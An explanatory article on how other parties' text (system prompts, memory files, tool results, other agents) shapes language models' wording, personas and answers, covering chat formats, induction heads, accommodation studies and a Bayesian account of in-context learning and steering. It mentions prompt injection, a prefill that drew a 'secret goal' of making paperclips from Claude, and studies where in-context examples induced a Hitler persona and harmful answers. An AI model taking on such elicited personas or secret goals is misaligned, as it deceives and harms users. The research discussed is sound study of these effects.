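# How the words of others change what a language model says and does

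## How other parties' words reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers first adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts well what comes next in a vast collection of documents. They then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its output depends heavily on the text it is given, and much of that text comes from other parties: the company that deploys the model, the person who types to it, the people who wrote the web pages it opens and, increasingly, other models. Their words can change its phrasing, the opinions it states, the character it presents and the actions it takes, without further training.

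A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If c stands for the text that the model starts from and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of its reply y, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

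p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

Everything to the right of a bar is the context, which is all the text a model has when it computes the next token. The context grows as the model replies, so the first words of a reply affect the later ones. Developers have long made use of this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, gives an example in which the programmer asks for the Latin word for ant, offers three lettered options, and writes the opening of Claude's reply, "The answer is (". Claude then adds one token, the letter C. Anthropic accepts such a "prefill" only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models; newer ones return an error.

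The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Anthropic explains that, by default, the programmer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. (In a newer option, still in testing, Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, which changes only where the text is stored.) Anything a model appears to remember is text that somebody has put back into its context and could have edited. A programmer can even make up "earlier replies" that Claude never wrote.

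### One request, piece by piece

Suppose that, partway through a conversation, a customer asks a travel company's assistant, which can look up the weather, whether to pack a coat for Tokyo. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format describes the exact format in which its gpt-oss models receive such a request. Every message starts with a special marker, followed by a short header giving the speaker's role, a second marker, the content, and a third marker that closes the message. The markers are themselves tokens, with numbers in the same vocabulary as ordinary words. The opening marker is token 200006 and the closing marker is token 200007.

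The request begins with a few lines giving the model's name, the date and how much reasoning it should do. The company's standing instructions come next, along with a list of the tools the model may call. OpenAI calls this part the "developer message", but most of the industry calls it the system prompt. The company's software might also add a line from a memory file, such as a note that this customer wants temperatures in Celsius. The customer's first question and the model's first reply follow, copied from the previous round, and then the new question about the coat.

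At this point the model writes a tool call, a line of structured text with the name of the weather function and the city. The model cannot run the function, so the software runs it and adds the result (20 degrees, sunny) as a new message. The header of that message has the function's name where a speaker's role would be. The software then sends the entire sequence through the model again, ending with the header of an empty assistant message, and the model continues from there.

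Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens, which a chat model continues like any other. If the programmer leaves off that last empty header, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. The markers also differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base that use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. A model can tell speakers apart only to the extent that its training has given these tokens an effect. This is one reason prompt injection, planting instructions in a page or file that a model will read, can work.

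An interlocutor is any party whose words enter the context as a message, and it need not be a person. Many models now work as agents, acting through tools over many steps, and agents write to one another. OpenAI's format has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) but none for another model, so a programmer passing on another agent's message has to put it under one of the five. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding agent, describes how such messages are delivered. Each agent in a team has its own context, and the software delivers messages between teammates through mailboxes, which are plain files on disk. A subordinate agent returns its result to the agent that called it. None of these agents can see another's context or computations, so they can influence each other only through text.

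Memory files work in a similar way, with a delay. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context and loads two kinds of file into it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. People write the first kind, which holds instructions such as which tests to run before saving a change. Colleagues often share an instruction file, so one person's sentence can reach every session that a team runs. Claude writes the second kind, which holds notes on corrections and preferences from earlier sessions, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes. Anthropic stresses that Claude treats these files as context and not as enforced settings, that long files lower compliance, and that Claude may follow either rule when two conflict. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a different arrangement, in which the model looks up its notes only when a task calls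 for them.

Software can remove text from a model's input as well as add it. OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI advises programmers to drop this chain of thought from the conversation history once the answer is complete, but to keep it while a tool call is in progress. A model therefore often reads its earlier conclusions without the reasoning that led to them.

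### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token of books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. To do this well, it has to capture a good deal about the people in those texts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. The researchers compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas.

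Such a model can already serve as a crude assistant. In 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new question, which made another helpful answer the most probable continuation. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the context change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Post-training, the second stage, makes the change permanent by adjusting the weights. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves the model's repertoire of characters largely in place and refines one of them, the Assistant, which becomes the default.

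Even after post-training, a few words can bring out a character other than the assistant. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other AI assistants, and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the rogue AI in thought experiments and fiction. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this goal, and think that the model drew on stories about AI from pretraining. This is a single sample, and the planted words made a sinister ending almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of how Claude behaves without them.

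No one, including its proponents, has settled how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. Anthropic writes in a shorter post, *persona selection model*, that post-training may give a model goals of its own that belong to no persona, and that the account may fit less well as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. A modest version of the account is enough for understanding the effects of context: a trained model has a strong default character and a capacity for others, and text can shift the balance between them.

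### Activations and directions

A language model computes internal numbers for each token, called activations, and uses them to produce the probabilities of the next token. A token's activations depend on that token and everything before it, so the word "bank" has different activations after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. Another party's words affect a model by changing its activations, which changes the probabilities of its next words.

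A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some concept varies. The clearest example for present purposes comes from work that Anthropic published on what it calls the Assistant Axis. The researchers took three models whose weights are openly available (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), prompted each to play 275 characters, among them an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded the activations while it answered. They then took the average activations of the Assistant and subtracted the average over the other characters:

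v = mean(h, Assistant) − mean(h, other characters)

Here h is the list of activations and v is the direction. In all three models, v lay close to the line along which the characters differed most. Consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end of that line, and ghosts and hermits were at the other end. The researchers also extracted the direction from some of the models before post-training and found it much the same, already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. That result favours the view that post-training builds on an existing character rather than creating one from nothing.

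A direction obtained in this way is so far only a correlation. To test whether it does anything, researchers use activation steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

When α was positive, which pushes towards the Assistant, the models resisted prompts to play a role more strongly. When it was negative, they took on other identities more readily, and some invented human life stories and years of professional experience. Earlier work by Templeton and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, found a similar effect with narrower traits. Injecting an internal feature for sarcasm or secrecy made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Steering and prompting thus act on the same internal quantities in different ways. A researcher can use a direction both to push a model and to measure how far a conversation has already pushed it.

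### Measuring the effect of context

Most studies of influence look only at the answers, before and after. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the comparison as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is a question, y the answer, ∅ an empty context and c whatever the model has read or discussed in between. They ask the question, let the model hold a debate or read a book, and ask the same question again. The difference is a belief shift. "Belief" here means no more than an answer or a choice of action, and Geng and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to it.

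The arrow compares two probabilities, but a researcher who sees only finished answers has to estimate them from samples, and samples vary. Say that a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, reads a long essay, and answers them again, and that 20 answers come out different. It is tempting to conclude that the essay changed a fifth of the model's opinions. Suppose, though, that on each question the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time. Two independent answers to the same question then differ with probability

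2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

and about 18 answers would have changed with no essay at all. The count also moves by about 4 from one run to the next through chance alone, so 20 changes would be no evidence of influence whatever. Had the model given its usual answer 99% of the time, chance would account for only about 2 changes, and 20 would be a striking result. Nobody can tell these cases apart without a control in which the same model answers the same questions twice, in two fresh contexts, with nothing in between.

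The direction of the changes also helps show whether they are due to random variation, which on average produces as many changes from yes to no as from no to yes. If 19 of the 20 changes go towards the essay's position and 1 goes against it, random variation is a poor explanation. An even split would leave the overall share of yes answers unchanged.

This safeguard fails when a study defines the direction of a shift relative to the model's own first answer. Geng and colleagues, for one of their measures, use ratings from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and score any movement away from the model's starting side as positive. A model with no settled view might answer 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Whichever answer it gives first, its next answer will be 50 on average, which scores as +10. The measured shift is therefore 10 points on average, even though nothing has influenced the model.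 The problem disappears when the ratings lie well to one side of neutral and is worst for questions on which the model wavers.

Geng and colleagues repeated their debate and persuasion runs with three random seeds, but in the main text they report no control in which a model is asked the same questions twice with nothing in between. Some of their figures suggest that the noise is modest in places. After GPT-5 had done web research on political topics, its stated shift on a set of political questions was only 1.7%, and a model whose answers often flipped by chance could hardly have scored so low. Noise may matter more for the safety questions in the debates, because they chose requests that one model accepted and another refused. A model is probably most likely to change its answer by chance on borderline requests like these.

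## How a model adapts to the other speaker's wording

When two people talk, each starts to reuse the other's words and grammar. In English, for example, a speaker can say "gave the man a book" or "gave a book to the man". Someone who has just heard one of these forms is more likely to use it to describe the next event, even an unrelated one. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from 2000 in which speakers matched the form of the previous sentence about 80% of the time when the verb was the same and 65% when it differed. If the sentences they heard were split evenly between the two forms, speakers who ignored them would have matched 50% of the time.

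Psychologists have two explanations for why people adapt to each other's wording. According to the priming account, hearing a word or construction makes it briefly easier to produce, and speakers repeat it without deciding to. According to the cooperation account, partners settle on shared wording because it saves effort and prevents misunderstanding. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, point out that both can be true. Automatic priming alone does not easily explain some evidence. For example, Knoeferle and colleagues cite work showing that people adapt more to a computer they believe is simple than to one they believe is advanced, whatever its real abilities.

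### The copying circuit

In a language model, priming means that a word or construction in the context raises the probability of the same word or construction in the reply. For single words, researchers know a good deal about how this happens. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them work together as a copying circuit. Suppose that a user mentions a surveyor called Ada Quill, that each name is one token, and that the model has just written "Ada" in its reply. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) sets out the mechanism, which in this case would run as follows:

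1. While the model reads the user's message, a "previous token head" in an early layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The activations at "Quill" now carry the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. Once "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer compares it with the information at earlier positions and finds the match at "Quill".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Quill" into the activations at the current position, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

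The model converts scores into probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i. Adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, so a token that had a 1% chance would now have a chance of about 36%.

Elhage and colleagues first found induction heads in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then defined them as heads that match an earlier passage and copy what followed it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), disabling these heads in small models harms in-context learning, and the heads emerge abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply.

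Later work describes a more complicated mechanism. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small models on a simple learning task and found several induction heads whose effects add up, each drawing on several previous token heads. Other heads match a run of tokens rather than a single token, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that these contribute substantially to in-context learning. It also describes copy-suppression heads, which counteract naive copying. How much a model repeats therefore depends on the balance between heads that promote copying and heads that restrain it. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* holds that the principle is the same.

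### Reusing grammar

Copying tokens explains why a model repeats a name or a technical term, but it does not obviously explain why a model reuses grammar. "Gave the man a book" and "sent a student the letter" have the same structure but share only the words "the" and "a". In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested whether grammar carries over when a model writes freely. They showed each of seven pretrained models, none of them post-trained, a complete sentence followed by the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the", and let the model finish it. A classifier then sorted the completions into the "to" form, the double-object form and everything else.

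For the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen3-8B, the share of completions in each form was as follows.

| What came before the unfinished sentence | "To" form | Double-object form |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| A sentence with neither form | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| A sentence with the other form | 19.6% | 4.0% |
| A sentence with the same form, unrelated in content | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| A sentence with the same form, about the same person | 35.3% | 28.2% |

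About half of the rise from 10.4% to 30.8% also appears after a sentence with the opposite form, because any sentence about giving or sending makes another one more likely. The form itself accounts for the remaining 11 percentage points. Across the seven models, this effect was between 4 and 11 points for the "to" form and between 3 and 7 for the double-object form. The double-object form is rarer and gained more in relative terms. In Qwen3-8B, its completions increased 2.5 times, compared with 1.6 times for the "to" form. People also show the strongest priming with unusual constructions.

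Repeated grammar is hard to separate from repeated vocabulary. The "to" form always contains the word "to", which a copying head could make more likely, so the double-object form is better evidence that the model is repeating grammar. Completions that repeated the grammar of the first sentence also repeated more of its words, as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences. Even when the two sentences were unrelated, Qwen3-8B's completions averaged 7.1 if they matched the form and 4.6 if they did not. When the second sentence began with a person from the first, the averages were 12.2 and 5.5. Pucci and colleagues leave open whether repeating the words leads the model to repeat the grammar or the reverse.

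The classifier's labels are also imperfect. Pucci and colleagues checked completions from three of the models by hand and found that the classifier was right 86% to 90% of the time overall, but only half of the EuroLLM-1.7B completions it labelled as the "to" form had that form. Errors spread evenly across the conditions would weaken a priming effect rather than create one. Still, when the researchers repeated the main analysis on 2,700 hand-labelled completions, only one comparison remained significant after statistical correction: Phi-2 used the "to" form in 22% of completions after an unrelated sentence with that form and in 6% with no context. The small sample may explain why the other comparisons were not significant.

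### Adaptation over a whole conversation

Psychologists usually think priming in people is short-lived. A model can reread the whole conversation at every token, so its adaptation may last longer. To test this, Kandra and colleagues used system prompts to give 17 copies of GPT-4o different speaking styles, and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They discarded 12 of the 136 conversations because the copies had begun to repeat themselves (see "Two models in conversation"). In the remaining 124, they checked whether the grammar rules that one copy used in the second half were ones its partner had used in the first half. For comparison, they made the same check against a speaker from a different conversation.

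A rule of average frequency had about 22% higher odds of appearing in the partner's first half than in the stranger's (a published coefficient of 0.198 on a logarithmic scale). The same method gave about 26% (0.228) for 650 telephone conversations between people. The margins of error are too wide to say that the two results differ.

In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues compared two of the agents in successive stretches of 200 words over 506 conversations. The agents' grammar grew steadily more alike, with the largest change near the start. That result alone could also mean that both agents gradually dropped their assigned styles and returned to GPT-4o's usual one. The comparison with strangers guards against this explanation, because an agent that returned to a common style would come to resemble strangers as much as its own partner.

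In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took English conversations from three collections (dialogues for language learners, film scripts and radio interviews) and had a model write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onward. They could then compare each reply directly with the original line at the same point in the conversation, which came from a person speaking or from a scriptwriter. They tested eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, from 1 to 70 billion weights, each with and without post-training, which made 48 combinations of model and collection.

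In 79% of these combinations, the model reused more of the previous turn's words than the human reply did, and in 62.5% its replies were closer in length to the previous turn. Post-trained models generally adapted less than pretrained ones, except that they repeated more proper nouns. Larger models adapted slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of this adaptation was spurious. Blevins and colleagues' measure for function words scores two turns as similar if they use a class of words at similar rates, including when neither uses it. In one example, a customer in a shop says "I will take ten". The human reply offers to add "some" flowers, while Llama 70B asks "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply scores as closer to the customer's style because neither contains a quantifier such as "some". But the model used fewer quantifiers than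 the human speakers about as often after a turn that contained one (28.6% of replies) as after a turn that did not (24.1%). Its replies scored as similar because both the model and the people it was answering used few quantifiers.

### Overlap and priming

The opposite habit can mislead as well. Suppose that a model uses some construction in 60% of its replies, whatever came before. When a user's message contains the construction, the reply will too, 60% of the time. The overlap is high, but the user has had no influence:

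P(in reply | in message) − P(in reply | not in message) = 0.60 − 0.60 = 0

If a model normally uses a construction in 5% of its replies, but in 15% after a user has used it, the overlap is only 15% but the priming effect is 10 percentage points. Comparing models by overlap alone would wrongly rank this model as less adaptive than one with a higher overlap but a smaller priming effect.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, looked for this confusion in the language-learner dialogues that Blevins and colleagues had used. Eberstadt checked whether each grammar rule in a human turn, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", also appeared in the reply. Post-training raised the odds of a match by 56%, and all eight post-trained models matched the previous turn more often than the human replies did. In the smallest Llama model,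 post-training raised the share of rules matched from 16% to 26%.

But post-trained models also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, as the model with the 60% habit would. Compared with an unrelated turn, the real previous turn still multiplied the odds of a match by 2.0 to 3.2 in the post-trained models and by 3.0 to 4.3 in the pretrained ones. Post-trained replies also tended to contain more grammatical structure, which gives more chances of a match. Eberstadt therefore measured conditional reuse, which holds the number of different rules in the reply constant. On this measure, post-training lowered the odds of a match by 40%.

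Eberstadt's figures only partly support the paper's title, which also claims that post-trained models show no more conditional reuse than people. With the number of rules held constant, five of the eight post-trained models had higher odds of a match than the human replies, by 18% to 69%, and the other three did not differ detectably. All eight pretrained models had roughly twice the odds of the human replies or more. Eberstadt did not compare the human replies with unrelated turns, so it is unknown whether the previous turn influences people as strongly as it does the models. The comparison is also uneven because the models had a 40-token limit and the people did not. In addition, a real previous turn has the same topic as the reply, which can make their grammar similar.

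These dialogues are short and artificial. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned to records of real conversations with ChatGPT, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in eight languages. The score in this study subtracts the base rate:

score = P(in reply | in message) − P(in reply)

In English, a common noun was 44 percentage points more likely than usual in ChatGPT's reply when the user had just used it. The increase was 14 points for users after ChatGPT used a noun, and 10 to 13 points in conversations between people. For function words, the increase was 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for users. ChatGPT showed a larger increase than its users in all eight languages.

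This is good evidence that models adapt in ordinary use, but the size of the gap is less certain. A little algebra shows that the score equals

P(not in message) × [P(in reply | in message) − P(in reply | not in message)]

The score therefore shrinks when nearly every message contains the feature. ChatGPT's answers are usually long, and a long answer almost always contains an article and a preposition, so users can hardly score well for matching ChatGPT's use of these words. Individual nouns are rarer, so this matters less for them, but a long answer also has more room to repeat the noun in a user's question. Blevins counted mainly nouns that have synonyms, to capture word choice and not merely topic. This helps, but someone who asks for a "story" will still usually get an answer containing that word.

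### Settling on a name

Unlike these measures, the game in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tests for cooperation, in which partners keep a wording because it has worked. One player describes an ambiguous figure made of geometric shapes, the other picks it out from a grid, and both learn whether the choice was right. They play 50 rounds, swapping roles, and each of ten figures comes up five times. Pairs of people quickly agreed on short names such as "the ice skater". Their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

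Pairs of GPT-5 models also improved, from 56% accuracy to 99%, and reused even more of each other's words than people did. But their descriptions hardly became shorter, going from 58 words to 56. Jones and colleagues think this is because long messages take a model no extra effort. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 did worst, with an accuracy of about 70% in the last rounds. GPT-5 often did not use the short names that people offered. In most pairings, players repeated a description more closely if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did not do this when it was describing figures to a person.

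Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and GPT-5 now repeated successful descriptions more closely than failed ones. Accuracy rose but was still well below that of human pairs. Copying a partner's words seems to help only a little when the partners see different things in the same figure.

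### Who the speaker seems to be

A person's wording also gives clues about who they are. Knoeferle and colleagues review evidence that older adults use more pronouns than younger ones when they tell a story, and that men and women differ somewhat in their use of pronouns, numbers and swear words. Models can distinguish speakers by such differences to some degree. Blevins and colleagues found that when a model took over one speaker's part in a conversation, its replies, like the human ones, resembled that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's on most measures.

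The language of a question can change the content of the answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), whose results Knoeferle and colleagues summarise, put questions from an international survey of values to several models in English and in Arabic. GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat answered more like Egyptian respondents when the questions were in Arabic. But another model, mT0-XXL, matched American respondents better in Arabic than in English. When the researchers told the models to answer as a particular kind of person, the models matched educated and upper-class respondents better than poorer and less educated ones, and men better than women.

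This evidence comes from old models and concerns whole languages and explicit descriptions of a person. It does not establish that a model gives different advice to someone who writes English in a regional dialect or with a learner's errors. Researchers could test this simply by asking the same question several times in each of two dialects and checking whether the answers differ more between the dialects than within each one.

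Researchers disagree about whether models should adapt to such differences. Kandra and colleagues consider adaptation necessary for a good dialogue system, because otherwise the user has to adapt. Knoeferle and colleagues see particular benefits for older people, who have more trouble with unfamiliar words, and for people using a second language. They also warn that a model that adapts to a user's values as well as their vocabulary may reinforce biases and create an echo chamber (see "How discussion, disagreement and reading change a model's opinions and choices"). Blevins and colleagues add that users may trust a model that adapts in a humanlike way more than its answers deserve.

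Another worry is that users will adapt to the model, and that differences of age, region and background will fade from their language. In Blevins's figures, users followed ChatGPT about as much as people follow one another, which is somewhat reassuring. But even steady, ordinary adaptation can add up over many conversations, and unlike a circle of friends, a widely used model pulls all of its users towards the same style.

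Knoeferle and colleagues suggest letting users choose, so that someone learning German could ask for a strict teacher and someone else could ask for a conversation partner who talks like them. This would work well for vocabulary and sentence length. The survey results suggest that limiting the choice to form would be harder, because a user who switches to Arabic for ease of reading may also get different answers.

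## Why context changes behaviour: messages as evidence

A copying circuit can explain why a user's word comes back in a model's reply, but not why a survey question may get a different answer in Arabic, or why fourteen sample conversations make a pretrained model answer like an assistant. In these cases the context contains no answer to copy. Many researchers think the model uses the text as evidence about the kind of document and who is speaking.

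Given a prompt x and a reply y, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They ask this about training examples, but the question applies equally well to earlier replies in a conversation. If the assistant in a transcript has answered five questions rudely, it is probably a rude character, so its sixth answer is more likely to be rude.

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical description of learning from clues, and in 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of it. On this account, pretraining gives the model a stock of hidden concepts, such as personas, topics and tasks. The model's reply y to a context c is then a blend of what each concept k would produce:

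p(y | c) = Σₖ p(y | k) × p(k | c)

The last factor is the weight of concept k after the model has read the context. Researchers call this weight the model's "belief" in k. If k is a persona, the weight is the probability that this persona is speaking. New text changes the weights and therefore the blend.

### From clues to odds

Suppose that there are only two candidates for the speaker: a target persona T and the default D, which is chiefly the ordinary Assistant. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

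P(T | c) / P(D | c) = P(T) / P(D) × P(c | T) / P(c | D)

The odds that T is speaking after the model reads the context (the posterior odds) equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the context if T is speaking divided by its probability if D is. Suppose T starts at odds of 1 to 49, a probability of 2%, and the model reads six messages, each only twice as likely to come from T as from D. The odds double six times and become 64 to 49, a probability of 57%.

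Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds to a running total, the log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a three-term formula that covers both prompting and activation steering. Each context in the paper consists of N questions, already answered as T would answer them.

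1. **The starting point.** The log of the prior odds is a constant, b. It is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has made unlikely.

2. **The examples.** Bigelow and colleagues borrow an assumption from research on how people learn rules: an example counts against a concept only when its answer is one that the concept would not give. Every example here fits T and none fits D, so the evidence for T should grow in proportion to N. In practice it grows more slowly. In 2024 Anil and colleagues gave models up to hundreds of examples and found that a model's surprise at each further one falls as a power law. If the surprise at the nth example, above some floor, is A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, then the total over N examples is roughly

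 A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence to match this sum. The discounted evidence is then γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

3. **Steering.** Assume that the log-odds of T are a weighted sum of the activations h, written w·h, plus a constant. Steering adds m·v to h, where v is the direction and m the strength (written α in the earlier steering formula), so the weighted sum becomes w·h + m(w·v). The added part, a·m with a = w·v, does not contain h, so it should be the same whatever the model has read. For this reason Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior.

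Putting the terms together gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The second line is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount in the second term to match earlier measurements. It does not follow from Bayes' rule, under which the evidence would grow in proportion to N if the examples were treated as independent. The formula is therefore partly a theory and partly a description of data.

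### Why a gradual cause can look sudden

The following numbers are made up for illustration. With b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −4 + 0.5√N.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds with a·m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
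| 144 | 2 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.95 |

The persona overtakes the default when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, this is (4 / 0.5)² = 64 examples. Steering towards the persona by a·m = 1 lowers it to (3 / 0.5)² = 36, and steering away by the same amount raises it to (5 / 0.5)² = 100.

The log-odds rise by 2 over the first 16 examples and by another 2 over the next 48. The probability rises by 10 percentage points in the first stretch and by 38 in the second, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the probability is close to 0 or 1 and steep in between. A small change in the context or the steering therefore changes the probability much more near the crossing point than far from it. Someone who samples only one reply at each length will see an even sharper change, from almost no persona answers to almost all persona answers.

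The rise looks sudden partly because of how researchers plot it. In this case the probability rises at a fairly steady rate, by an average of 0.6 points per example up to 16 examples, 0.8 points from 16 to 64 and 0.5 points from 64 to 144. But researchers often plot N on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 16 to 64 is as wide as the step from 1 to 4, so the same rise looks steep.

The threshold is clearer when the persona starts out much less likely. With b = −10 and γ = 1, the persona's probability is only 2% after 36 examples, but it reaches 12% at 64, 50% at 100 and 88% at 144. A tester who stopped at 36 and looked only at the replies would probably conclude that the examples had no effect, although they had already supplied 6 of the 10 units of evidence needed to reach 50%. The tester could avoid this mistake by also recording the probability of the persona's answer.

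### Tests on persona questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five questionnaires of 1,000 questions each. Three were about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two were about moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Every question asks whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by repeating whichever word it has just read, which makes the experiment a better test of inference than of copying.

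The context held between 0 and 128 answered questions. At each of 25 lengths, the researchers drew 100 random series of examples, and they repeated this at 29 steering strengths. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model and averaged them over the 100 series. For each model and questionnaire, they fitted a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages.

In the main test, the researchers left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the questionnaires, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the crossing point N*, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively.

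These are strong results, but they support the formula better than they support its Bayesian interpretation. When probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right places will correlate highly with them. Predicting the crossing points is a harder test because it depends on where exactly the curve rises. Bigelow and colleagues also held out only steering strengths, not example counts, so the formula filled gaps between strengths at context lengths it had already been fitted to. This did not test whether the formula could be fitted to short contexts and then predict behaviour in long ones, which would be more useful for safety testing.

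The main tests used small models and two possible answers. In additional experiments, the formula fitted the larger Llama 3.1 70B just as well (0.98), and this model matched the personas after only a few examples. The formula also worked for a task with three labels, in which the model had to learn a scrambled meaning of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" (0.96), but it still compared only two hypotheses, the usual labels and the scrambled ones. The formula fitted less well for traits that the models already tended to claim, such as an interest in science (0.87).

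The fitted values are all averages, so the formula does not describe how any single conversation develops. The average over 100 series of examples could be a smooth S-curve even if each series caused an abrupt jump at a different length. Bigelow and colleagues also set the model's belief in the persona equal to the probability that it gives the persona's answer, so they did not measure belief separately from behaviour.

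Steering follows the formula only within a limited range, which for Llama 3.1 8B was about −3 to 3 on the three darker traits and −1.5 to 1.5 on the nihilism questionnaires. Outside these ranges, its answers approached 50/50, even after many examples. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) points to a likely reason. Steering in a straight line took models far from their natural range of behaviour, while steering along a curve fitted to their activations kept them close to it. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in Phi-4-mini, another small model.

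### Characters and stories

Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested the formula on something closer to a whole character in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers, and then asked the model for its name, birthplace and similar details. With about six facts in the context, half of the answers matched Hitler's, and the share rose along a sigmoid that fitted the formula well. Mixing ordinary assistant answers in with the facts slowed the change, as expected if those answers count as evidence against the Hitler character.

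The model also gave worse answers to unrelated questions, such as questions about gender roles, although none of the facts dealt with politics or ethics. We would expect this if the model had inferred a character and then answered as that character. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues likewise found that narrow examples in the context led models from four families to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

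Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no effect on the model's persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts do not point to any character the model has learned well. The Bayesian account implies something like this, since evidence can raise a concept's weight only if it has some weight to begin with. But Berczi and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the failures, and did not measure the prior weights independently.

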